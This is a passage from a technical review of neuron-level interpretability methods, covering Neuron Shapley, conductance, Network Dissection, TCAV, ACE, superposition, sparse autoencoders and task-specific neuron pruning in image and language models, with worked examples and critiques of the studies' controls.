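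These four neurons are not the signature of any task, however. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing three to seven such neurons reduced the score to zero on all seven tests that Qin and colleagues tried, from coding to factual questions. A neuron can have a very high Shapley value because the model can't do anything without it.

Backups also make it harder to find circuits, the small sets of parts that a model uses for a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested its main method on a tiny model in which either of two parts was enough, and the method found only one of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest also working in the opposite direction, starting with activations from a corrupted prompt and restoring the correct ones. If either of two parts is enough,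 restoring either one brings back the answer, so this approach finds both. But it can miss parts that only work together, so Chen and colleagues combine the two directions.

The Shapley value takes account of every combination, but it can still hide important interactions. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that help if both are working or both are off, and do harm if only one is working. Suppose V is 1 if both or neither are working and 0 otherwise. The neuron added first lowers V from 1 to 0, and the other raises it back to 1. Each neuron comes first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Leave-one-out scoring would do better here, giving each neuron a score of 1, because removing either one from the full network lowers V from 1 to 0. The same reviewer warned that a neuron with a Shapley value of zero might still be significant.

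Scoring pairs of neurons can reveal what the average conceals. One measure of the interaction between neurons i and j is

I(i, j) = V(all) − V(without i) − V(without j) + V(without both)

For A and B in the three-neuron network, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the negative sign means that they are backups for each other. For the two neurons that must be both on or both off, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, used a similar measure to find cooperating groups of neurons in language models trained to rank search results. Removing these groups lowered performance on new kinds of data three to five times as much as removing groups found by ordinary clustering. (Their formula has an extra minus sign, which makes backups positive, although they describe positive pairs as cooperating.)

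### Estimating the scores

Inception-v3, the image network that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. The number of possible sets of filters has more than 5,000 digits, so they had to estimate the Shapley values from a sample.

"Neuron Shapley" switched the filters off one at a time in a random order, recording the change in accuracy at each step on a random batch of 128 photographs, then repeated this with new orders. The average change for each filter is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

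Most of these measurements are unnecessary because switching off about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break the network. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stopped each run when accuracy fell below a threshold (20% in one appendix, 10% in another) and counted the remaining filters as contributing nothing in that run. This avoids more than 90% of the measurements.

In a large network, Neuron Shapley may give very low scores to filters that back each other up, because the network stops working early in each removal order. Suppose it stops working once about 10% of its filters are gone, and that removing a particular filter before then lowers performance by one percentage point. That filter is among the first 10% removed in 10% of orders, and in the rest its removal has no effect. If the filter has an exact backup, its removal matters only when the backup has already gone and the network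 still works. Both are among the first 10% in about 1% of orders, and the backup goes first in half of these, or 0.5%. The filter's score is therefore about 20 times lower than it would be without a backup, whereas in the three-neuron network A's score was only four times lower than C's. Even exact Shapley values would have this problem, since most of the networks they average over hardly work.

The last saving comes from a method for multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Ghorbani and Zou wanted the 100 highest-scoring filters and did not need precise scores for the others. After each run, they calculated a range of plausible values for every filter's score. If the 100th-highest estimate is 0.004, a filter with a range of 0.006 to 0.008 is almost certainly in the top 100, and one with a range of 0 to 0.001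 is almost certainly not. The next run measures only the filters whose ranges include 0.004, such as one with a range of 0.003 to 0.005.

The width of the range comes from a statistical bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a filter's score after t measurements is at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + (7/3) ln(2/δ) / (t − 1)

This bound is too loose to be of much use for most filters. Ghorbani and Zou used δ = 0.1 and about 3,000 random orders for Inception-v3, so the second term alone is at least 0.0023. If the filters shared the network's 74% accuracy equally, each would score only about 0.00004.

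A direct comparison of the bandit method with ordinary sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, is more reassuring. The bandit method needed only 8.7% as many measurements, and the two methods ranked the filters in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

### A few filters that the whole network needs

Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou computed the scores on half of the 50,000 validation photographs and measured these accuracies on the other half, so the drop is not specific to the photographs used to choose the filters.

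The filters that matter this much, about 0.2% of the total, are important for images in general, so they are poor candidates for the signature of a task, like the critical neurons in language models. Many of the top 100 are in early layers, where the highest-scoring ones respond to features such as white or black areas and vertical stripes. The top filters in later layers respond to broader properties, such as how colourful or crowded a photograph is.

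### Filters for zebras and dumbbells

To find the filters that matter for recognising a single class, Ghorbani and Zou changed V to the share of that class's photographs that the network labels correctly. They also excluded the 20% of filters with the highest scores for overall accuracy, or about 3,400 filters. When they removed the 40 remaining filters with the highest scores for the class, the network became much worse at recognising that class, but its overall accuracy stayed about the same. They show this for carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells.

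This is fairly good evidence that the filters matter more for the chosen class than for most others. But overall accuracy covers 1,000 classes, so misclassifying every zebra would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if the same filters were essential for nine other striped animals and objects, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. A better test would measure the drop in accuracy for each of the other classes separately, especially the similar ones.

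The exclusion step also affects what "class-specific" means. Recognising a zebra presumably requires many of the general filters too, so a list without them omits part of what the network uses. Without the exclusion, though, the lists for different classes might share many filters. The choice of 20% therefore helps determine how distinct the signatures look.

Some of the filters are easy to understand. One of the most important for zebras responds to diagonal stripes, and one for dumbbells responds to dumbbell shapes. Another important dumbbell filter responds to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. Earlier work on automatic concept discovery found the same link. The arm filter helps the network recognise dumbbells in these photographs, but it may be useless for a dumbbell on the floor. It could also be active on a photograph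 of a tennis player, so its activity alone wouldn't show that a photograph contains a dumbbell.

Networks that learn several tasks in turn tend to forget the earlier ones. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang, 2026) uses task-specific filters to counter this. The researchers trained a network on one group of classes, calculated Shapley values, froze the weights of the filters with the highest values, and moved on to the next group. With ImageNet split into ten groups, the network reached 57.8% accuracy when told which group each photograph belonged to. Another method, which also freezes part of the network but selects that part differently, reached 48.7%.

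Frozen filters can't change, so the lack of forgetting is no evidence that these were the right filters to freeze. The difference in accuracy is better evidence that the choice of filters matters, though the two methods may differ in other ways. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen filters would have been a useful control.

### Comparison with conductance

The main rival to Neuron Shapley was conductance, with which Dhamdhere and colleagues extended Integrated Gradients to neurons inside the network. At each step from a blank image to the real one, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the derivative of the network's output with respect to that activation. The conductance is the sum over all the steps:

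conductance of neuron y = Σ (∂F/∂y) × (change in y)

where F is the network's output. In any one layer, the conductances of all the neurons add up to the difference between the network's output on the real image and on the blank one.

Conductance scores filters for one image at a time. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the network's prediction for a photograph. They had to remove more than ten filters for only 3 of the 100 photographs.

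They also averaged the scores over each class and tested whether the top filters could identify it. For each of four sets of five classes, they trained a small classifier on ten filters. It was right 82% of the time with the filters that had the highest conductance and 49% with the most active ones, while guessing would give 20%. Selecting neurons by contribution can therefore give a better signature than selecting them by activity, even if the classifier reads only their activations.

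Ghorbani and Zou found that Neuron Shapley did even better than conductance. They needed about twice as many filters to break Inception-v3 when they chose the filters by conductance. The table shows the results for recognising carousels.

| Filters removed | Accuracy, chosen by conductance | Accuracy, chosen by Neuron Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 64% | 20% |
| Top 20 | 40% | 8% |

The comparison for the whole network was unfair because, as the reviewer pointed out, the Shapley values used 25,000 photographs and the conductances only 100, or one for every ten classes. The carousel comparison is fairer because both methods used 25 photographs. However, it covers only one class, and Ghorbani and Zou tested their class-specific filters on just 25 other photographs, so an accuracy of 8% means the network classified two of them correctly.

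Neuron Shapley also has a built-in advantage in the test, because it chooses filters by measuring the effect of removing them in groups, and the test also removes them in groups. Choosing filters this way is reasonable if the aim is to find those whose removal does the most damage. It is less clear that the method better explains how the intact network recognises a carousel.

Ghorbani and Zou report that, on a cluster of 100 machines, Neuron Shapley took 21 hours and conductance took 19. But Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already shown how to calculate conductance from ordinary derivatives, and one backward pass through the network gives these for a whole layer. With 100 photographs and 50 steps, this would take about 5,000 passes per layer. Neuron Shapley removes neurons in 3,000 orders, with up to about 1,500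 removals in each, so it could require 4.5 million measurements, each on 128 photographs.

### Repairing a face classifier

A neuron's Shapley value is negative if the network would, on average, perform better without it. Ghorbani and Zou used negative values to repair a SqueezeNet trained to classify faces as male or female. The network was 98.0% accurate on ordinary test images of celebrities, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in a second set of photographs designed to represent four groups equally. They set V to accuracy on half of this second set, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half.

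Accuracy for Black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average to only 88.7%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

Ghorbani and Zou call these "unfair filters", but a simpler explanation for part of the improvement is that the network may have become more inclined to answer "female" for everyone. Accuracy on Black women rose by 27.2 percentage points. If they make up a quarter of the photographs, this alone would raise the average by 6.8 points, which is the whole increase. Accuracy on white women also rose substantially, so accuracy on men must have fallen. Such a shift would still be a worthwhile repair, but it wouldn't mean that the network had contained a separate mechanism for misclassifying Black women. The reviewer asked what the filters respond to, and looking at the photographs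 that activate them would help to settle this.

### How the scores depend on the set-up

In another experiment, V was an attacker's success rate at fooling Inception-v3 with tiny changes to images, minus the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The filters' scores under this V had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with their scores for ordinary accuracy. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. But a new attack designed for the altered network still worked, so these filters may show how one set of attacks works without being a general signature of an attack.

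A neuron's Shapley value also depends on what replaces its output when it is removed. If a neuron outputs 5 for every input, fixing it at its average changes nothing, so its Shapley value is zero, but setting it to 0 could disrupt every later layer and give it a very high score. Qin and colleagues used zeros. If their critical neurons normally have large and nearly constant activations, replacing those activations with their averages might do much less harm. That would be worth testing before concluding that the model relies on the information in these neurons.

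Training also affects how concentrated the scores are. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which randomly switches off filters during training and so encourages the network to develop backups. More of this network's filters scored close to zero. Removing nearly half of all its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, did little damage, but removing the 30 highest-scoring still destroyed its performance.

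In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) studied how training affects small networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a network with 200 hidden neurons, removing the top 40 lowered accuracy to 50%. When training had penalised large weights, the same removal reduced accuracy to chance. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights produced a few neurons that each mattered for several digits. In Shi and colleagues' arithmetic networks, by contrast, a similar penalty made the weights more specialised. Digits such as 4 and 9 have similar shapes, so sharing neurons may be more useful for them than for five different arithmetic rules.

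### Shapley values in language models

Scoring a language model's neurons this way would take much more computation. Even the fairly small Gemma 3 4B has about 20 times as many neurons as Inception-v3 has filters, and measuring its performance takes longer. Researchers studying single neurons therefore often use quicker estimates such as attribution patching, and Shapley values have mostly been useful for parts of a model larger than a neuron.

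Dixit and colleagues applied Shapley values to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. They calculated how much each of the 256 experts contributed to each of nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. Even with only 1,000 random orders of the experts, the calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

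In the first six layers, the experts that mattered for one task generally mattered for all. In the later layers, related tasks such as addition and subtraction still relied on similar experts, but arithmetic, languages and capitals relied on different ones. Because these results come from removing experts, they are better evidence of specialisation than differences in activity. However, the tasks also had very different inputs. Mixtral chooses two experts per layer for each token, so an expert that handles digits could contribute to all three kinds of arithmetic without doing any arithmetic.

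The researchers also tested the arithmetic scores on school mathematics word problems, which the intact model solved about 65% of the time. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 with the highest scores reduced it to zero. But those 40 may include experts needed for every task, because removing a single expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy on the nine original tasks by 16%. Excluding such experts first, as Ghorbani and Zou did with filters, would show whether the rest matter specifically for mathematics.

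More recent methods adapt the idea. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) treats whole layers as the players, measures performance by perplexity, and approximates the layers' Shapley values to decide which to remove. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) scores single neurons with a different formula, and looks for neurons that hinder a task as well as those that help. *SHAPE* (2026) scores experts without removing any. It uses records of which experts the model uses together on a task, and splits the credit equally among the experts in each combination. This is much faster, but it measures how the model routes its tokens, and an expert that the model uses often may still contribute little to the answer.

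## Matching activations to human concepts

Researchers often name neurons after what they seem to respond to. In the Neuron Shapley experiments, for example, one of the most important filters for recognising zebras responds to diagonal stripes. People usually choose such names by looking at a handful of images, which is unreliable. Network Dissection is more systematic and searches for the concept that best fits a given neuron. TCAV starts with a concept and finds a direction (a weighted combination of many neurons' activations) that represents it.

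### From a neuron to a concept

For Network Dissection, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. Most labels show which pixels the concept covers. For each filter, the researchers set a cutoff that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They enlarged the filter's map of activations to the size of the image, marked the pixels above the cutoff, and compared these with the pixels labelled for each concept:

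IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

This score, called intersection over union, is the Jaccard overlap applied to pixels, with both counts summed over the images. A filter counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. One reason for a low threshold is that each filter marks only 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a filter that marks nothing else can score at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1. To reach 0.04, about 42% of the filter's marked pixels must lie on the concept. But if the concept covers only 0.5% of pixels, 8% is enough, so more than 90% of the pixels marked by a "lamp detector" could lie on something other than lamps.

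Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the image regions that most strongly activated each filter. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human-written ones. These percentages cover only the filters that people could interpret, 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

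The researchers also tested whether random mixtures of neurons match concepts as well as single neurons do. They used a rotation to replace the 256 filters with 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, so the network gives exactly the same answers as before if the next layer reverses it. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that concepts line up with single neurons more often than they would by chance, at least in this network. It doesn't show that the network uses a lamp detector to recognise rooms with lamps, because Network Dissection never removes the filter to see what changes.

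### From a concept to a direction

TCAV measures whether a concept affects a network's predictions. To test the concept "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect images of striped things and random images, record the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of a photograph x to the concept is then

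S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where ∇h(x) lists the derivatives of the score for a class, such as zebra, with respect to each activation in the layer. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the derivatives for four zebra photographs are (1, 1), (2, −1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), the sensitivities are 1.4, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.7. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept that slightly helps on every photograph scores 1, while one that helps a lot on half of them and slightly hurts on the rest scores 0.5.

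Even a random set of images will produce a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test eliminated a high score for "dotted" on zebras. But a stable direction can still have the wrong name, because it represents whatever the examples have in common. For example, when the researchers sorted images of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, pinstripes came first.

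They also ran an experiment in which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. But 50 people who looked at saliency maps could tell whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

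TCAV also uses derivatives, so it can miss a concept whose effect has already levelled off, as saliency did with "hate" in the film-review example. If a zebra photograph has plenty of stripes, moving its activations slightly further in the "stripes" direction may not raise the zebra score, even if the network would fail to recognise the zebra without any stripes.

### Discovering concepts automatically

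TCAV users have to think of a concept and collect examples of it, so the method can miss concepts that nobody thinks to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani and colleagues introduced ACE, an algorithm that finds concepts automatically. They applied it to 100 classes in Inception-v3.

For each class, ACE starts with 50 photographs and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives about 7,250 segments per class. The large segments tend to contain whole objects, and the small ones contain parts or textures. ACE resizes each segment to fit the network's input, runs it through the network, and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations and keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster.

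Next, ACE discards clusters that have very few segments or come from only one or a few photographs. A patch of grass in a single photograph of a police van, for example, is unlikely to represent a concept that applies to police vans in general. Finally, ACE calculates a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as examples of the concept.

ACE attributes predictions to clusters in activation space, not to single neurons. Both the distance between two segments and the TCAV direction depend on all the activations in the layer. ACE can therefore find that the police logo is important for predicting police vans even if no neuron responds mainly to police logos.

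Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters make sense to people. They showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked which one did not belong. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would give 17%. In a second test, participants saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym, so people often recognised that segments belonged together but named them differently.

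The group then used 1,000 new photographs to test whether the concepts affect the network's predictions. Restoring only the segments that belonged to the five highest-scoring concepts brought accuracy back to about 80% of its original level. Removing those segments made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. As a control, the group added or removed concepts in random order. However, the highest-scoring concepts may also cover more of the photograph, so a control that removed the same number of pixels would be better.

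In another test, the researchers pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. The network could classify such an image as "zebra" from pieces of zebra skin, without an animal shape. It classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time.

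ACE also showed that players' jerseys were more important than the ball for recognising basketball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so jerseys probably help the network recognise basketball in the same way that arms help it recognise dumbbells. ACE can split what looks like one concept into several. It found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores.

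### When the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested how easily saliency maps change. They took 512 photographs that an image network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8, on what is normally a scale of 0 to 255. The photographs looked the same to people, and the network gave the same answers with about the same confidence. But even when the changes were random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods tested: plain derivatives, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

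They also adjusted the photograph over 300 small steps to change the explanation as much as possible. These changes had a much larger effect than random ones. In one photograph of a truck, they moved the region marked as important to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to fool.

A simple network shows how this can happen. Suppose its score is the larger of two inputs, x₁ and x₂. At (1.00, 0.99) the score is 1.00, and the derivative assigns all the importance to x₁. At (0.99, 1.00) the score is still 1.00, but the derivative assigns it all to x₂. The derivative is correct in both cases, and the researchers make the same point about real networks, where the explanation changes because the network's sensitivity to its inputs changes.

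They tested the importance of pixels and training examples, not neurons. But many neuron attribution scores also use derivatives, so they could have the same problem. If x₁ and x₂ were the activations of two neurons, the activations would hardly change between the two inputs, but the list of important neurons would change completely. A signature based on attributions for a single prompt may therefore not hold when the wording changes slightly. Averaging over many prompts should help. Researchers can measure the remaining instability by rewording the prompts without changing the answers and calculating how much the lists of top neurons overlap.

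### Why one neuron can have several meanings

A label such as "the neuron for stripes" suggests that the neuron responds only to stripes, which is false if the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The label also suggests that the network represents stripes only in that neuron. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being striped) than it has dimensions.

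In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

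The directions to neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, measuring along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each value and then applying ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, leaves only feature 1 above zero, so the network can recover it. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, the measurement is only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is absent. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely present together.

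In the pentagon, each of the two numbers changes with most or all of the features, so neither has a single meaning. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other very little. If a real network stores features this way, silencing one neuron will weaken several unrelated features without completely removing any of them.

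In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes that could use only a few neurons, sometimes just one, to detect more than 100 features. In the early layers, many neurons responded to long lists of unrelated word sequences, and the models represented phrases such as "social security" with combinations of these neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single feature, such as whether the text was Python code.

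Even these neurons are hard to label with certainty, because the label can depend on the comparison used. A probe trained to tell politicians' names from random words may select a neuron that responds to any person's name. If it is trained to tell politicians from other people, it may select a neuron for politics in general. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot conclusively show that any neuron has only one meaning.

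### Sparse autoencoders

The main response to superposition is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split the activations into features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. For a list of activations x, an SAE calculates the strength of each feature i and then tries to rebuild x:

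f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here w_i and b_i determine when the feature is active, d_i is its direction, and b is a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second encourages the SAE to use few features at a time.

The largest of their SAEs had about 34 million features, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. Automatically written descriptions fitted randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons. But 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, and the SAEs may have left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a signature made of SAE features could miss a good deal.

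More fundamentally, an SAE can rebuild the activations from the wrong features. In the pentagon, adding the directions of features 1 and 3 gives 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. If features 1 and 3 are both active, an SAE can therefore use feature 2 alone and make no error. Its penalty would be 0.62, compared with 2 for using features 1 and 3, so training would favour the wrong feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often this kind of failure happens. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.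 When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the others still recovered almost none.

The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models, including Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with restricted parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
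| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show whether an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the restricted SAEs were not entirely random. One version required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means identical. These SAEs could still learn a lot, because such a direction could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a meaningful feature, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach only 0.02.

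Average scores can also hide poor results for the features that matter most. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features making up the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate each other. In a typical SAE, with thousands of features, the ten most often active accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs for over 30%.

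Neither of these studies compared SAE features with raw neurons, but Arora and colleagues did. They found that circuits of raw neurons could be as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. SAE features may still be easier to name, and they can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But there is no strong evidence that they are generally better than neurons for showing how a model does a task.

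### Measuring the uncertainty in neuron labels

Researchers who label raw neurons should measure how much the labels depend on the choice of prompts. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, developed a way to do this and applied it to the 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming. The concepts are parts of the Python language, such as the word "for" when it starts a loop.

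The method uses three sets of automatically generated prompts. Set A contains "for" loops, set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment, and set C contains ordinary code. Each activation x becomes

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the neuron's average and standard deviation on set C at similar positions in the code. A neuron's score is its average z on set A minus its average z on set B. For example, if a neuron has μ = 3 and σ = 0.5, and averages 4.2 on loops and 3.4 on other uses of "for", its score is 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6. All the neurons' scores together form the concept's profile.

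Wilam then generated sets A and B a second time, with different names and surrounding code, and compared the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. For "for" loops, the two lists shared 87% of their neurons, while random lists would share 5%. About 940 of the 7,373 neurons on the list would therefore change with a new set of prompts. This figure is the closest the method comes to an error rate, but it doesn't measure how many neurons are mislabelled. It is also probably too low, because both sets of prompts used the same eight basic types of loop.

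In another check, Wilam shuffled the labels of sets A and B for 31 concepts. The real profile was always at least seven times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones, so the profiles are very unlikely to be noise. But they also depend on the surrounding code. Varying how often different kinds of code appeared around the concept typically changed the profile more than twice as much as generating new prompts did. For "for" loops, 49% of the neurons were also sensitive to the length of the prompt.

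The results also show how specific a label needs to be. Python uses "for" both in ordinary loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The top neurons for these two uses overlapped by only about 25%. Even within ordinary loops, the top neurons for indented and unindented uses overlapped by only 49%, partly because the model represents the indented word as a different token.

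Finally, Wilam silenced the top neurons for 16 concepts at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. For the median concept, this made the correct token about a third less likely than silencing random neurons did. For "try", which introduces code that might fail, it made the correct token nearly 400 times less likely. The neurons clearly affect these predictions, but many are top neurons for several concepts, so silencing them might worsen predictions of almost any Python code. Silencing the top neurons for a different concept would be a better control than silencing random ones.

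## Removing a task's neurons from language models

If a group of neurons is the signature of a task, removing those neurons should harm that task and leave other tasks mostly intact. Several research teams have tested this in language models, and their results seem to conflict. In some large models, arithmetic and grammar depend on mostly different neurons. But in some small models, few of the neurons that matter for one example of a task also matter for most of its other examples.

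### Selective pruning

An early attempt to remove a whole ability chose the neurons by their activity. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to make models worse at computer code without harming their performance on ordinary text. They scored each neuron by

score = (average size of activation on code) / (average size of activation on other text + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. The researchers deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores and repeated this, because other neurons sometimes take over the work of deleted ones.

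In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on ordinary text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on ordinary text had fallen by 20%. The method was selective, but it also considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

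Code's brackets, indentation and unusual spacing make it look very different from prose. Pochinkov and Schoots point out that the deleted neurons might therefore handle the format of code rather than knowledge of programming. They did not test how much retraining would restore the lost ability.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) applied a similar method to many kinds of text in Mistral 7B. For each kind, they aimed to remove enough neurons to lower next-token accuracy on it by 20%, then tested the model on other texts and on exam questions. Removing the neurons for abstracts of medical papers lowered accuracy on professional medicine questions to 62% of its original level and left accuracy on professional law questions unchanged, so these neurons seem to be a signature of medical knowledge. Removing the neurons for court opinions had no effect on accuracy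 on the law questions, so those neurons may track the style of legal documents. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers lowered accuracy more on proceedings of the European Parliament than on philosophy papers.

Pochinkov and colleagues repeated the analysis on an untrained copy of the model with random weights. The neurons they selected for different kinds of text overlapped in a pattern partly similar to the trained model's. They suggest that training refines structure that is already present. A simpler explanation is that texts with similar words produce similar activations even in a random network. Under both explanations, some of the overlap between related texts does not come from learned abilities.

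### Attribution patching

More recent experiments choose neurons by their estimated contribution to the answer. The usual method is attribution patching, the multiplication of activation differences by gradients described earlier. With "86 + 15 =" as the original prompt and "86 + 16 =" as the alternative, let m be the model's score for "101" minus its score for "102". The attribution score of neuron i is then

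score_i = (z_i on the original prompt − z_i on the alternative prompt) × ∂m/∂z_i

where z_i is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much m would fall if the neuron had its alternative value.

This is much faster than swapping the neurons one at a time, but the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose m rises by 4 for each unit of a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the alternative, swapping it changes m by 4. But the gradient is 0 at the original activation and 4 at the alternative, so the score is either 0 or 8, depending on where the researchers calculate the gradient.

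Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, even if the model couldn't add without it. It therefore selects neurons carrying the information that decides between the two answers and leaves out those the model needs for both.

### A cross-task test in six large models

Han and colleagues used attribution patching to compare 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They grouped the tasks into four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A typical social question is how Ali feels after winning a competition, and the alternative prompt changes "won" to "lost". For each task, they measured every neuron's score at the last token of the prompt and added up the scores over all the examples. They then kept the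 top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

The lists of top neurons for two tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, which means the two lists had only about 23% of their neurons in common. The average overlap for tasks in different domains was 3.0%, still far more than the 0.05% or so expected by chance for lists this short.

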